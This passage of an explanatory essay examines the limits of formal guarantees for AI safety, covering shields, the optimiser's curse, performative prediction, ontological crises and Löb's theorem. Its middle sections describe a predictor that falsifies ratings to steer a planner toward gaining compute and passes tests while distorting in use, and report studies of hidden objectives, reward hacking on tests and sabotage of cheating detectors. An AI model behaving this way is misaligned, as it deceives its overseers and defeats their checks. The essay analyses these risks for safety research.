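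This is a good reason to think internal complexity need not lead to more specification errors. But the outer specification would still be hard to write. According to the proposal itself, the goods and the relevant physics would be difficult to describe. The factory is also a favourable example. A doctor, a teacher or a negotiator can't work behind a wall, because most of the job is dealing with people. For such jobs, the interface would have to describe much of what makes human values complex.

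### A guard that can overrule a learned controller

Isolation controls which channels a part can use, but not what the part does with them. A program with permission to operate a valve can still flood the building. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed in the 1990s, a complicated controller proposes each action and a guard checks it before it takes effect. If the guard rejects the action, a simpler, verified controller takes over.

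The proof uses a set of recoverable states, R. Every state in R is safe, and from any of them the simple controller can keep the system in R. The guard approves a proposed action only if every state that could follow is also in R. If the system starts in R, it stays there:

1. If the guard approves an action, the next state is in R, because the guard has checked this.
2. If the guard rejects the action, the simple controller acts, and the next state is in R by the proof about that controller.

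So "the state is in R" is an invariant, whatever the complicated controller proposes. Sha cited the Boeing 777 as an example of a similar arrangement. Its sophisticated flight-control program has a backup based on the simpler, well-tested control laws of the older 747.

Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues combined such guards with reinforcement learning in 2018 and called them shields. In one simulated task, the learner controlled the water level in a 100-litre tank by opening or closing the inflow valve. It had to hold each new setting for at least three seconds to avoid wearing out the valve. It received more reward for using less energy, and the shield kept the tank from overflowing or running dry.

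A simplified version shows how a designer can calculate the guard's rules. Suppose the level must stay between 5 and 95 litres. With the valve open, the level rises by anything from 0 to 2 litres a second. With the valve closed, it falls by anything from 0 to 1 litre a second. When the learner is free to change the setting, the guard applies these limits:

| Valve now | Learner's proposal | Guard approves if the level is |
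|---|---|---|
| Closed | Open it | At most 89 litres |
| Open | Leave it open | At most 93 litres |
| Open | Close it | At least 8 litres |
| Closed | Leave it closed | At least 6 litres |

The limit for opening the valve is 89 litres because the level could rise by 2 litres in each of the next three seconds and reach 95. Leaving it open commits the learner to only one more second, so a limit of 93 litres is low enough. The lower limits follow in the same way. At every level from 5 to 95 litres, the guard approves at least one of the two settings, so there is always a safe option. Between 8 and 89 litres, which covers 81 of the 90 permitted litres, it approves anything the learner proposes.

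The proof doesn't show that the learner saves energy, or even that it learns anything. It also relies on the figures for water flow. If someone drains 2 litres a second instead of 1, a valve that closes at 8 litres could let the level fall to 2. A guard's proof is always about a model of the process the guard controls, and that model may be wrong.

A shield can operate from the beginning of training, when a learner's actions are almost random. In the experiments by Alshiekh and colleagues, shielded learners followed the safety rules during training and often collected reward faster than learners without a shield. This is plausible, since they spent no time on disastrous actions. But the tasks were small simulations with simple rules. The designer has to find the set R, which takes much more computation as the number of relevant quantities grows. There must also be a safe action in every state,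 and an aircraft in flight can't simply stop, as a factory robot usually can.

### AI systems that write proofs

These designs mostly require skilled human labour, and AI systems have begun to do some of it. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*, which Baoding He and colleagues published in 2026, separates verification into writing the specification and constructing the proof, both of which take an immense amount of human work. The paper addresses only proof construction. It combines a language model with an interactive theorem prover and tests the combination on theorems about seL4. Such proofs are difficult partly because they depend on many lemmas and techniques specific to a single project. An earlier set of test problems from seL4 avoided much of this difficulty by using relatively easy theorems with very short proofs.

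Other recent work gives AI systems more of the job. *Goedel-Code-Prover* (2026) uses hierarchical search, which breaks a theorem into smaller statements, or lemmas, and then tries to prove them. In Yudkowsky's account of chip verification, the engineer chose these lemmas. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) also applies language models to seL4. *SWE-Proof* (2026) examines whether language models can resolve problems in real software and supply machine-checked proofs with the changes. That ability would matter for maintenance, because even a small change to verified code can invalidate hundreds of lines of proof.

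Proof writing suits unreliable AI systems because the checker rejects their mistakes. If a system has a 10% chance of proving a lemma on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 succeeds is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. The failed attempts only waste computing time. In practice, attempts aren't independent, and a system that misinterprets a lemma may fail the same way every time. The people who run the checker must forbid shortcuts, such as adding the theorem as an axiom or using the command that proof assistants usually have for temporarily accepting an unproved statement.

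Success on seL4 is easier to interpret than success on a new system, but it may also be easier to achieve. The researchers know that the specification makes sense and that each theorem has a proof, because people have already written one. The seL4 team has published its proofs online, so a language model may have seen some of them in training. A new project would have none of these advantages, so even a high success rate on old theorems doesn't show how much work it would take to verify a new kernel.

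The saving also depends on how much of the work is proof writing. Suppose a project spends two person-years on the specification and eight on the proof. An AI system that does three-quarters of the proof work reduces the total from ten person-years to four, apart from the cost of computing. If it does all of the proof work, the two person-years of specification work remain. An AI could draft the specification as well, but people would still have to judge whether the draft expresses what they want.

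In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expected advanced AI to make far more ambitious proofs possible. They argued that people could soon build powerful AGIs that provably satisfy human-specified requirements, and that no other approach would guarantee safe and controlled AGI. Progress in automated proof makes one part of their plan more realistic, but it doesn't help much with requirements that nobody knows how to write down.

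### Properties that are cheap to state and check

Unlike "good for people", factors, register assignments, memory permissions and water levels are each definable in a few lines of code and quick for a computer to test. Programmers can also prove that an AI program uses only certain operating-system functions, stops within a fixed number of steps or never changes its own code. These properties are useful, but a program that has them can still give terrible advice.

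Some properties are easy to state but take a lot of work to check. In chess, the claim that White can force checkmate in ten moves is exact, but proving it requires an answer to every defence. If Black has 30 legal replies after each of White's first nine moves, there are 30⁹, or about 20 trillion, lines of play to cover. A clever argument may shorten the work in a particular position, but no known method always does. The claim that an economic plan will benefit a city over the next 20 years involves many more possibilities, and there is no agreed list of them.

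Designers can substitute a property that is easier to check. They might let an AI spend at most $1,000 a day, or act only after a person presses an approval button. A small verified guard could enforce either rule perfectly. But an AI can do considerable harm with $1,000, and it can get approval by misleading the person. A stricter rule would prevent more of this harm, but also more of the work people wanted the AI to do.

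## When does an unexamined part break the guarantee?

A verified kernel can stop a predictor from altering the planner, but the planner still acts on the predictor's reports. The 2e bound assumes every report is accurate to within e, and even ordinary random error makes this harder to achieve as the list of actions grows.

### High ratings tend to be overestimates

Suppose that ten actions are all worth 0, and that P's error on each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. P is unbiased, since it overrates an action as often as it underrates one. But the planner picks the action with the highest rating, which is almost always one that P has overrated. On average, that rating is about 1.5 too high. With 1,000 actions it is about 3.2 too high, and with a million about 4.9.

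This effect is the optimiser's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who choose the option with the highest estimate should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if no single estimate is biased. In their simplest example, three options are all worth 0, and the highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average.

For n equally good actions with independent errors, the expected overestimate is

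n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the height of the bell curve at x and Φ(x) is the probability that a rating falls below x. Any of the n actions may win. It wins with a rating of x if it receives that rating and the other n − 1 all fall below it, which has probability Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹. The integral has no simple general solution, but Chen and Tyler (1999) found a good approximation, the value that a single rating stays below with probability 0.5264 to the power 1/n. For 1,000 actions it gives 3.22, and the exact figure is 3.24.

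The planner loses nothing in these examples because every action is equally good. When the actions differ, the overestimate is smaller, but the planner can choose wrongly. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction to *The Optimizer's Curse* gives figures for three options with evenly spaced true values. When the values are 1 apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73% of the time. At a spacing of 3, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the best option is chosen 98% of the time. The original paper gave a disappointment of only 0.22 for a spacing of 1 because of a simulation error.

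The usual remedy is to move each rating towards the average for actions of its kind, and to move unreliable ratings further. Let m be the average true value of such actions, s the standard deviation of their true values, and t the standard deviation of P's error on this action. If all the distributions are normal, the corrected rating is

m + (rating − m) × s² / (s² + t²).

Suppose m is 5 and s is 2. P rates action A at 10 with t = 1, and action B at 12 with t = 3. The corrected ratings are 9 for A and about 7.2 for B, so the planner now picks A. If t were the same for both actions, the correction would lower both ratings but leave their order unchanged. The correction would then matter only when the planner compared A or B with something of known value, such as doing nothing.

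This remedy requires a prior (here m and s) and a model of how accurate the estimates are, as *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* points out. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a method of this kind at Meta. It reduced bias more than existing methods did and gave more reliable margins of error, even when the data departed substantially from the method's assumptions. That is encouraging for a company that makes many similar decisions and can see how they turn out, but an AI considering an action that nobody has tried has no such record for estimating t.

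A better interface helps here, because it lets the planner require P to report t with every rating. But the correction will fail if P underestimates its own errors. To rely on the winner, we would have to prove something about P's errors on the actions most likely to win, which are often the most unusual ones on the list.

### A predictor that steers the planner

A learned part could pursue an inner objective, which is an aim that nobody wrote into the goal. Random errors favour a particular action only by chance, but an inner objective could favour the same kind of action every time. Suppose training has produced a predictor that also pursues more computing power for itself. Action A is truly worth 10 and action B is worth 7, but B would add processors to the predictor's machine. If the predictor reports 10 for A and 10.1 for B, the planner carries out B.

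For every action on the list, some set of ratings will make the planner choose it. A predictor that has information about how the planner works can therefore determine the outcome by itself. The ranking theorem still holds when this happens.

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger and colleagues gave the best-known argument that such objectives might arise. Training keeps whatever performs well on the training tasks. On hard tasks, this may be a program that searches for good answers by some measure of its own. They called such a program a mesa-optimiser. Many measures can produce the same behaviour in training and different behaviour afterwards, so training may not select the intended one. They called their work "still only speculative" and acknowledged that the problem would not arise if advanced systems were very unlikely to contain mesa-optimisers.

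Experiments have since made part of the argument less speculative. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic reported training a language model to pursue a hidden objective. The model gave answers with features that reward models, the programs that score answers during training, supposedly overrated, such as chocolate in recipes. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to its internal numbers and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send it messages, did not.

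In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues described a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks, for example by making a test program report success without solving the problem. The model then misbehaved in ways nobody had trained it to. When the researchers asked it to help write software to detect this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the work about 12% of the time.

Together, the two experiments show that training can produce aims the designers did not intend, and that questioning a system may not reveal them. But neither involved a predictor that shaped its forecasts to steer a separate planner. Marks and colleagues gave their model its objective on purpose, and MacDiarmid and colleagues had given theirs documents that described ways to cheat. Four teams are too few to measure how much inside access helps, though the result is what we would expect if outside testing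 is weaker.

Testing P's accuracy doesn't solve the problem. Random tests can miss rare distortions just as they miss rare errors, and if P can distinguish tests from real use, it can answer every test correctly and still distort its answers in use. The guarantee requires that P's answers depend only on the evidence about outcomes, and not on what the planner will do with them. That is a claim about how P produces its answers, so no finite list of past answers can establish it.

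Designers can make steering harder without inspecting P. If P returns outcomes and the planner applies the goal function U to them, P needs information about U to work out which false report will have the desired effect, though it may be able to infer U from the planner's past choices. Designers can also compare several separately trained predictors, but this helps only if the predictors don't share the same inner objective.

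Another possibility is to reward P only for accuracy. Suppose that an event has a probability of p and P reports q. The penalty is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't. The average penalty is then

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

An honest report, q = p, gives the smallest penalty. P therefore has no reason to lie if it pursues the lowest penalty, but training with a penalty may produce a part that pursues something else. The calculation also treats p as fixed. If P's report can influence the event, P can reduce the second term, p(1 − p), by making the event nearly certain or nearly impossible.

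### Predictions that change what they predict

The economist Oskar Morgenstern, who much later helped to found game theory, argued that this kind of influence makes economic forecasting impossible. An authoritative forecast changes what people do, and so changes the economy it describes. Machine learning researchers now call this effect performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers optimise a model, its predictions alter the environment, and the model then receives different data from the data it was optimised on.

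According to *Performative Prediction* (2023), Herbert Simon, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani answered Morgenstern in 1954 by showing that an accurate forecast can exist if outcomes vary continuously with forecasts. Suppose a public forecast of a q-minute delay on a bridge causes some drivers to avoid it, so that the real delay is f(q) = 30 − q/2 minutes. A forecast of 30 minutes produces a delay of only 15, but a forecast of 20 produces a delay of 20, so it is accurate even though it changes the traffic.

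Suppose that forecasts and delays both lie between 0 and 60 minutes. The delay can't be below a forecast of 0 or above a forecast of 60. If f, which gives the delay that follows each forecast, is continuous, its graph must therefore meet the line on which forecast and delay are equal, so at least one forecast is correct. If f isn't continuous, there may be no correct forecast. For example, if every driver avoids the bridge when the forecast is 20 minutes or more, the delay might be 40 minutes after any forecast below 20 and 5 minutes after any other.

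An accurate forecast may also be hard to learn. Suppose that each day's forecast is the previous day's delay. In the first example, the forecasts run 30, 15, 22.5, 18.75 and so on, approaching 20. If drivers react more strongly, so that f(q) = 60 − 2q, then 20 is still the accurate forecast, but a forecast of 22 leads to 16, then 28, then 4, moving further from 20 each time. If a change in the forecast always changes the delay by at most k times as much, each round multiplies the error by at most k, so the forecasts converge when k is less than 1. We would have to prove that such a limit holds, and it is a fact about the drivers, not the predictor.

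In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) proved the more optimistic result that a forecaster can always predict social events efficiently by a statistical standard of accuracy, however the forecasts affect the events. The bridge with no correct forecast shows why a statistical standard is easier to meet. Someone who forecasts just under 20 minutes on three days out of seven and just over 20 on the other four produces an average delay of (3 × 40 + 4 × 5)/7 = 20 minutes, which matches the average forecast even though every forecast is badly wrong.

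Perdomo also found that accurate predictions of this kind are often undesirable. Suppose a forecast of certain failure would start a run on a bank, while a forecast of certain survival would reassure its customers. Either forecast would come true and incur no penalty. A forecast of 50% that left the bank with a 50% chance of failure would incur an average penalty of 0.25. The predictor can therefore lower its penalty by removing the uncertainty, whether it saves the bank or ruins it.

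Much of this trouble is avoided if only the planner can see P's ratings. The ratings then affect the world only through the action, which P is already supposed to take into account. The designers can restrict who sees the ratings without examining P. This won't be enough if other people can work out the ratings from the AI's behaviour, as traders might.

Secrecy also doesn't help a predictor that learns from the results of its own advice. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) gives the example of doctors using a prediction that someone will develop a condition to prevent it. Suppose 100 patients each have a 40% risk without treatment, P reports this correctly, and preventive treatment lowers the risk to 10%. About ten of them become ill. If P learns from their records that such patients have a 10% risk, the doctors may stop the treatment, in which case about 40 of the next 100 would become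 ill.

The natural fix is to have P estimate the risk with treatment and the risk without it separately. A planner needs a separate estimate for each action anyway. But if the doctors treat every patient of this type, the records contain no untreated ones to learn from. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) studies a similar problem in cases such as Zillow, a property company whose price estimates affect what houses sell for. If houses with the same features always receive the same estimate, we can't tell from sales alone how much of the price came from the features and how much from the estimate. Someone has to vary the estimates or know in advance what form their effect takes.

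### Influence outside the interface

Everything so far assumes that P affects the rest of the system only through its reports. *MIRI's Approach* recounts a 2002 experiment by Bird and Layzell that shows how a part can use a channel nobody included in the design. They used a genetic algorithm to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One solution did not use the capacitors a human engineer would rely on. Instead, it used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from a nearby computer.

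The search kept whatever produced the right signal; it wasn't designed to escape anything. The designers hadn't listed the tracks as an antenna among the components. A more capable search might find more of these channels, and a formal proof can't rule out a channel that is missing from its model of the machine.

Shared memory gives a more direct route to the planner. In 2014, Yoongu Kim and colleagues showed that if a program reads one row of a memory chip many times in quick succession, electrical disturbance can flip bits in neighbouring rows. They produced such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested. A program that only reads its own memory, with the kernel's permission, can therefore change another program's memory. The kernel's proof is still valid, because working hardware is one of its assumptions.

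A single flipped bit can change the planner's choice. In the usual 64-bit format for decimal numbers, flipping one bit turns an action's rating from 0.5 into about 9 × 10³⁰⁷. The planner would then carry out that action whatever the alternatives were. A rule that rejects any rating above 1,000 would catch this error, but flipping a different bit turns 0.5 into 1, which looks normal.

A commenter on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky's 2008 blog post, had a similar worry about overflow, in which a number becomes too large for the space that stores it. If an overflow could raise the value that an AI assigns to cheesecake from 10⁻³ to 10⁵⁰, the commenter wrote, its builders would need very strong assurance that no overflow could occur, and that assurance would have to extend to the hardware.

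We would need to know that the interface lists every channel by which P can affect the planner. Engineers can make this more plausible without looking inside P by running P and the planner on separate machines, using memory that detects and corrects flipped bits, and having two computers compare their results before the system acts. These measures can't give mathematical certainty, because the claim is about physical objects, but they work the same way for a simple predictor as for one with a trillion learned numbers.

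### A goal in the predictor's concepts

In the safer version of the planner, P describes the possible outcomes and the planner applies U to the descriptions. Even if the planner's code is perfect and the interface is secure, U depends on what the descriptions mean. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, examined what happens when an AI replaces its ontology, the set of things and states in terms of which it models the world. His example is a goal of keeping part of a room at a certain temperature, which the programmer defined by the movement of atoms. If the AI adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic or clearly defined objects, it can no longer use the old definition to determine which outcomes are good.

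De Blanc proposed translating the new states into the old ones. Let φ(o | s) be the probability that the new state s corresponds to the old state o. The value of s is then

U_new(s) = Σ φ(o | s) U_old(o),

where the sum covers all the old states. To find φ, his program looked for translations in both directions that let each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. It compared their predictions about how actions change the state and about what the AI would observe.

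He tested this on an AI that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then learns that there are five. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one. It matched the new second position with the old second, the new fourth with the old third, and the new middle position about equally with the old second and third. The right-hand end kept its value of 1 and every other position had a value of 0, as most people would expect.

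The result is less clear if the AI instead wants to stand in the second position. The same translation then gives the new middle position a value of 0.503. Whether standing there should count as half a success depends on why somebody wanted the AI in the second position, and neither model contains that information. De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It covers only models with finitely many states and takes too much computation for large ones.

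Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of the AI's sensor readings, since the set of possible readings doesn't change. De Blanc rejected this option because people want changes in the world, and sensor readings are only a proxy for them. An AI with such a goal might manipulate its sensors, much as the self-improving AIXI in Yudkowsky's example might manipulate its reward channel.

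The AI in the corridor at least detects that its model has changed, but in a neural network, a concept can change without any new model or error message. Suppose a hospital's predictor describes each outcome by 100 learned numbers, and U rewards the 37th, which has closely tracked how many patients recover. After further training, the same number tracks how many patients leave the hospital. The planner now favours sending sick people home. P's output still has the right form, and the ranking theorem holds before and after the change.

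A fixed vocabulary can prevent this for outcomes that people can count. The interface might require P to predict how many patients will be alive after 30 days, and the hospital can later compare the answer with its records. The meaning of "the patient gave real consent" or "the patient is better off" is much harder to fix. P would have to translate its own concepts into those words, and the error could be in the translation. To rule that out, we would have to show that the translation keeps its intended meaning whenever P learns something, including in situations without records.

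### Is doing the right thing a module?

The modular view is that designers can settle an AI's goal and leave the means to the AI. Yudkowsky wrote in a mailing-list post of 6 September 2000 that beyond a certain level of intelligence, people can tell an AI what to do but not how to do it. Three weeks later, in *Frontiers of Friendly AI*, Yudkowsky (2000) raised a difficulty for this view. An AI spends most of its time on subgoals such as playing chess, and the best way to play chess doesn't obviously depend on whether its final goal is friendly or hostile. The AI will therefore learn a great deal about its subgoals and very little about its final goal, which will stay "crystalline and brittle". He asked whether later versions of the AI might give the subgoals priority.

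Yudkowsky invited other people to find the answer before he gave his own. Dan Fabulich replied the same day that such a shift would be desirable, because an AI should work out its own goals in pursuit of the truth. He did not explain how to prevent it. He also expected that inspecting an AI's inner workings for signs of deception would become unfeasible very early. The following April, in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*, Yudkowsky (2001) announced a long paper that covered, among many other topics, "subgoal stomps", his term for subgoals that override the goals they are supposed to serve.

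The planner in the ranking theorem resists this failure because it calculates the value of every action from U, so a subgoal has value only through its contribution to U. If winning at chess stops contributing to U, its value falls to 0, however much P knows about chess. But the shortcuts that select which plans to rate can still cause the failure. If a shortcut learned from years of chess proposes only chess plans, the subgoal controls what the AI does, even though U still ranks every plan on the list.

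Eight years later, Yudkowsky put the objection to modularity more strongly. In the discussion under *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Legg argued that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. Yudkowsky answered that Friendliness problems are AGI problems, and that "Do the right thing" is not a module, it is the AI. The comment can be attributed to him because Legg's next message quotes part of it and is addressed to "Eli". Legg replied that Yudkowsky's small group had chosen a harder version of the problem and had fewer methods available, so other people would probably build a powerful AGI first.

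Yudkowsky's remark is right about goal modules added to a finished AI. A perfectly written U does little good if the predictor steers the planner or if U's terms have changed meaning. But this doesn't mean a proof must cover every part in full. Yudkowsky wanted only a conditional guarantee, and the practical question is how much evidence each condition requires about a part.

Engineers can deal with hidden channels by improving the interface and the hardware. They can reduce the effects of published predictions by controlling who sees them and asking about each action separately, though they may also have to study how people react. Interface changes help less with the optimiser's curse. Correcting for it requires knowing the sizes of P's errors, which people can estimate from its record as long as new actions resemble old ones. A fixed vocabulary protects goals about countable outcomes. To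 deal with inner objectives, or with goals that depend on concepts nobody can check against records, engineers need to know what happens inside the predictor.

The modular view is therefore most convincing for predictors with a narrow task. A program that forecasts rainfall from a fixed set of measurements has no information about the planner, so it can't adjust its forecasts to the planner's choices. A predictor that can forecast what people and organisations will do may also be able to forecast the planner. If it can, its past accuracy is much weaker evidence that its next answer will be accurate.

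## Does the guarantee survive self-modification?

Evidence about a predictor or a planner goes out of date when the system rewrites that part. Yudkowsky wanted his 2005 invariant to hold through every rewrite, and he thought only proof could ensure this, because the small risks in each rewrite add up.

### How small risks accumulate

If each change independently has a probability p of losing the goal, the goal survives n changes with probability (1 − p)ⁿ:

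| Risk per change | Goal survives 1,000 changes | Goal survives a billion changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | Practically never |
| 1 in a million | 99.9% | Practically never |
| 1 in 100 billion | Almost always | 99% |

Yudkowsky had something like a billion changes in mind. He warned that people who settle for a design they think has a 40% chance of working may never study it closely enough to see that its real chance is near zero. Testing can't establish a risk as low as the one in the last row. To be 95% confident that a failure rate is below p, we need about 3/p trials without a failure, which here means 300 billion test changes.

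The figure of 37% depends heavily on the assumption that the changes fail independently. Suppose instead that the only risk is a 0.001 chance that the designers' theory of goals contains a flaw that would ruin the first change. If the first change goes well, so will the rest, and the goal has a 99.9% chance of surviving all 1,000. At the other extreme, suppose that exactly one of the 1,000 changes is fatal and nobody knows which. Each change still has a risk of 0.001, but the goal is certain not to survive them all.

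The chance of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. If each change has a one-in-a-million chance of failure, 1,000 changes therefore carry a total risk of at most 0.1%, whether or not the failures are independent.

The risk per change may also vary. If it starts at 0.001 and halves with each change because the AI gets better at checking its work, the total risk stays below 0.002 no matter how many changes follow. But an AI that has lost part of its goal will judge the next change by what remains, so one error can make others more likely. It also has no reason to restore the missing part, unless something outside it keeps a copy of the original goal.

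A proof helps by replacing many separate judgements with a few shared assumptions. If the axioms or the specification are wrong, they are wrong from the start, so later self-modifications add no risk from that source. Hardware faults can still accumulate, so Yudkowsky confined the proof to events inside a processor, where engineers can make faults extremely rare.

### Approving a successor without predicting it

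The proof has to cover new versions that are smarter than the system that approves them. If the old system could predict every action of its successor, it would have done the successor's thinking itself and wouldn't need it. It must therefore approve the design on general grounds, much as people can expect a chess program to win without knowing its moves.

*Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 technical report by Fallenstein and Soares from Yudkowsky's institute, discusses how to make an agent's reasoning about its future versions reliable even if those versions are far more intelligent. The name refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who held that people can't foresee what a superhuman intelligence will do. The online entry *Vingean reflection* gives a rule for proofs about a successor, which is to mention its actions only inside quantifiers, phrases such as "for every". The old system should try to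 prove "for every action b, if my successor does b, then b is safe" rather than "my successor will do b, and b is safe".

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, want a formal account of the problem that such a system is supposed to solve, and another of why the practical system should be expected to solve it. They accept that the second account must wait until someone can build the system. They also leave ordinary program verification to the large community already working on it, so they concentrate on questions such as how a system can trust its successor.

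### Löb's theorem

Let F be a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □S be the statement "F proves S". It seems natural for F to prove □S → S for every S, since this only expresses confidence in F's own proofs. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that F can't do this unless it proves everything:

if F proves □S → S, then F proves S.

Let S be "0 = 1". If F is consistent, it doesn't prove S, so by Löb's theorem it doesn't prove "if F proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1" either. That statement is equivalent to F being consistent, so Löb's theorem implies Gödel's result that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

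The proof uses a self-referring sentence L that is equivalent in F to □L → S, which means "if F proves L, then S".

1. If F proves L, then F can check that proof and so prove □L as well. From L and □L it follows that S, so F also proves S. F can carry out this whole argument itself, so it proves □L → □S.
2. Suppose that F proves □S → S. Together with step 1, this gives a proof in F of □L → S.
3. But □L → S is equivalent to L, so F proves L.
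4. F can check this proof too, so it proves □L. By step 2, it then proves S.

Suppose an agent A takes an action only if F proves the action is safe, where "safe" means whatever property the designers chose. A is considering whether to build B, a smarter agent with the same rule and the same F. By reading B's code, A can prove that B will take an action b only if □Safe(b), meaning that F proves Safe(b). But to approve B, A needs to prove that B will take b only if Safe(b).

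The missing step is □Safe(b) → Safe(b), or "whatever my successor proves safe is safe". By Löb's theorem, F can prove this for a particular b only if it can prove that b is safe. If F proved it for every b, F would also prove that starting a nuclear war is safe. So A has to examine B's possible actions one at a time, although it was supposed to approve B without doing that.

Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this difficulty in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013). They compared a design that approves copies or improvements of itself to a tile repeated across a floor.

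One critic of the institute suggested simply requiring a proof of safety with every proposed change. A defender replied that the work on tiling starts from this rule, and that the obstacle appears when the system tries to find the proof. Most changes don't run into it. For example, a proof that a new sorting routine works doesn't involve □. The obstacle arises when the new version will act on proofs that the old version hasn't seen.

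### A chain of weaker and weaker systems

A system can prove that a weaker system is reliable. Let T₀ be F, and let T₁ be F with the extra axioms "if T₀ proves S, then S", one for each statement S. Let T₂ add the same axioms about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses T₉₉, because T₁₀₀ has the axiom "if T₉₉ proves that b is safe, then b is safe". That successor can approve one that uses T₉₈.

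After 100 rewrites, the agent uses T₀ and can't approve another successor in this way. Starting at T₁,₀₀₀,₀₀₀ would only delay the end of the chain. Even a system that contains all the numbered ones and can approve a successor at any level would have only finitely many steps left once it picked a level. The method also gives the weakest logic to the smartest agents, which are the most likely to need strong mathematics.

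Attempts to avoid the end of the chain led to what Yudkowsky called the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must ensure that someone eventually presses a button. If it fully trusts its successor to ensure this, it can leave the job to that successor, which can leave it to the next one. Every agent can justify waiting, and nobody presses the button.

People outside the system can avoid the obstacle more easily. If they accept F, they can also accept that its proofs are reliable, and conclude that every agent that takes only actions F proves safe will act safely. They are then reasoning in something like T₁. Löb's theorem limits what a system can prove about itself, so a system may be safe even if it can't prove that it is.

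Davis's theorem prover relies on this difference. To approve a new checker, the old rules must prove "if the new checker accepts S, then □S", but they don't have to prove □S → S, which Davis's users take on trust. An AI could replace its checker many times in this way without descending the chain, but its rules would never become stronger than the ones it started with.

### Agents that estimate instead of proving

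The difficulty is different for an agent that acts on probabilities. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he didn't show that probabilistic agents trust their successors. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport try to show this for agents that choose the action with the highest expected value. By their definition, an agent trusts a later version of itself if it wouldn't prefer to modify that version when given the chance. A property tiles if earlier versions trust later ones to have it.

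Some ways of making decisions fail this test for reasons unrelated to Löb's theorem. Suppose that a perfect predictor of people's choices tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $100, but only if the agent would have paid after heads. Before the toss, being an agent that pays is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 10 = $45 on average. After heads, paying only loses $10, so an agent that looks only at its present situation would refuse. Before the toss, such an agent would therefore want to rewrite itself so that it would pay.

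Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this by choosing the action that the agent would have wanted to commit to in advance. One version picks a complete policy, with an action for every possible observation. Demski and colleagues give a short proof that such an agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. For any policy that includes self-modification, some other policy produces the same outward behaviour without it, and the two are equally good if only behaviour affects the reward. But this agent has already chosen all its future actions in one enormous calculation, so the proof doesn't show how to trust a successor that can't be predicted.

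Dai's earlier version chooses one action at a time, which is more realistic but can lead the agent to a worse combination of choices. Suppose it will press a red or a green button on two occasions, with no memory of its first choice. It gets $10 for green both times, $5 for red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks it will choose red on the other occasion with probability q, red is worth 5q and green is worth 10(1 − q). When q is above 2/3, it chooses red, although green twice would be better. Such an agent could gain by rewriting itself to press green both times.

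The main theorem of Demski and colleagues covers this version when such conflicts don't arise. The agent has to know only that it will follow its decision rule later, not what it will do. The theorem also assumes that each self-modification changes just one other choice and can't force further self-modifications. The first assumption is a severe restriction because real changes to a program usually affect many choices at once.

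The agent must also expect its later choice to turn out at least as well as the best option it can identify now. Suppose tomorrow it can take action A, worth 10, or action B, worth 6. It may be unsure which one its rule will select, but it must value "whatever I choose tomorrow" at 10 or more. If it fears a mistake and values its choice at only 8, a self-modification that forces it to take A looks better by 2. The paper calls this assumption "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle", because the agent must know how good its future choice will be without knowing what that choice will be.

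A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, lets the agent undervalue its future choice by up to ε. The theorem then shows that no self-modification looks better by more than the same ε, so in the example the advantage is at most 2. But a planner that always takes the highest-rated action would still modify itself for any positive advantage. The follow-up therefore requires ε to shrink to zero as the agent learns, for all the available self-modifications together, but doesn't guarantee that it will.

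These theorems concern what an agent prefers, given its beliefs. They don't rule out accidental changes to itself, or changes it rates as exactly equal to leaving itself alone. They also apply to an agent with a terrible goal. Demski and colleagues describe their results as preliminary sketches, still far from offering practical advice. They hope to build on logical induction, a method for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them, but logical induction doesn't yet support a suitable version of updateless decision theory.

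### The Gödel machine

Jürgen Schmidhuber had described a self-improving machine that relies on proof in 2003. His Gödel machine starts with an ordinary program for its task and a second program that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe the hardware, the machine's own code, what it knows about its environment, and the utility it should maximise. It runs in a cycle:

1. The search produces a candidate replacement for any part of the software, including the search itself.
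2. It looks for a proof that switching now would give higher expected utility than continuing with the old program and searching further.
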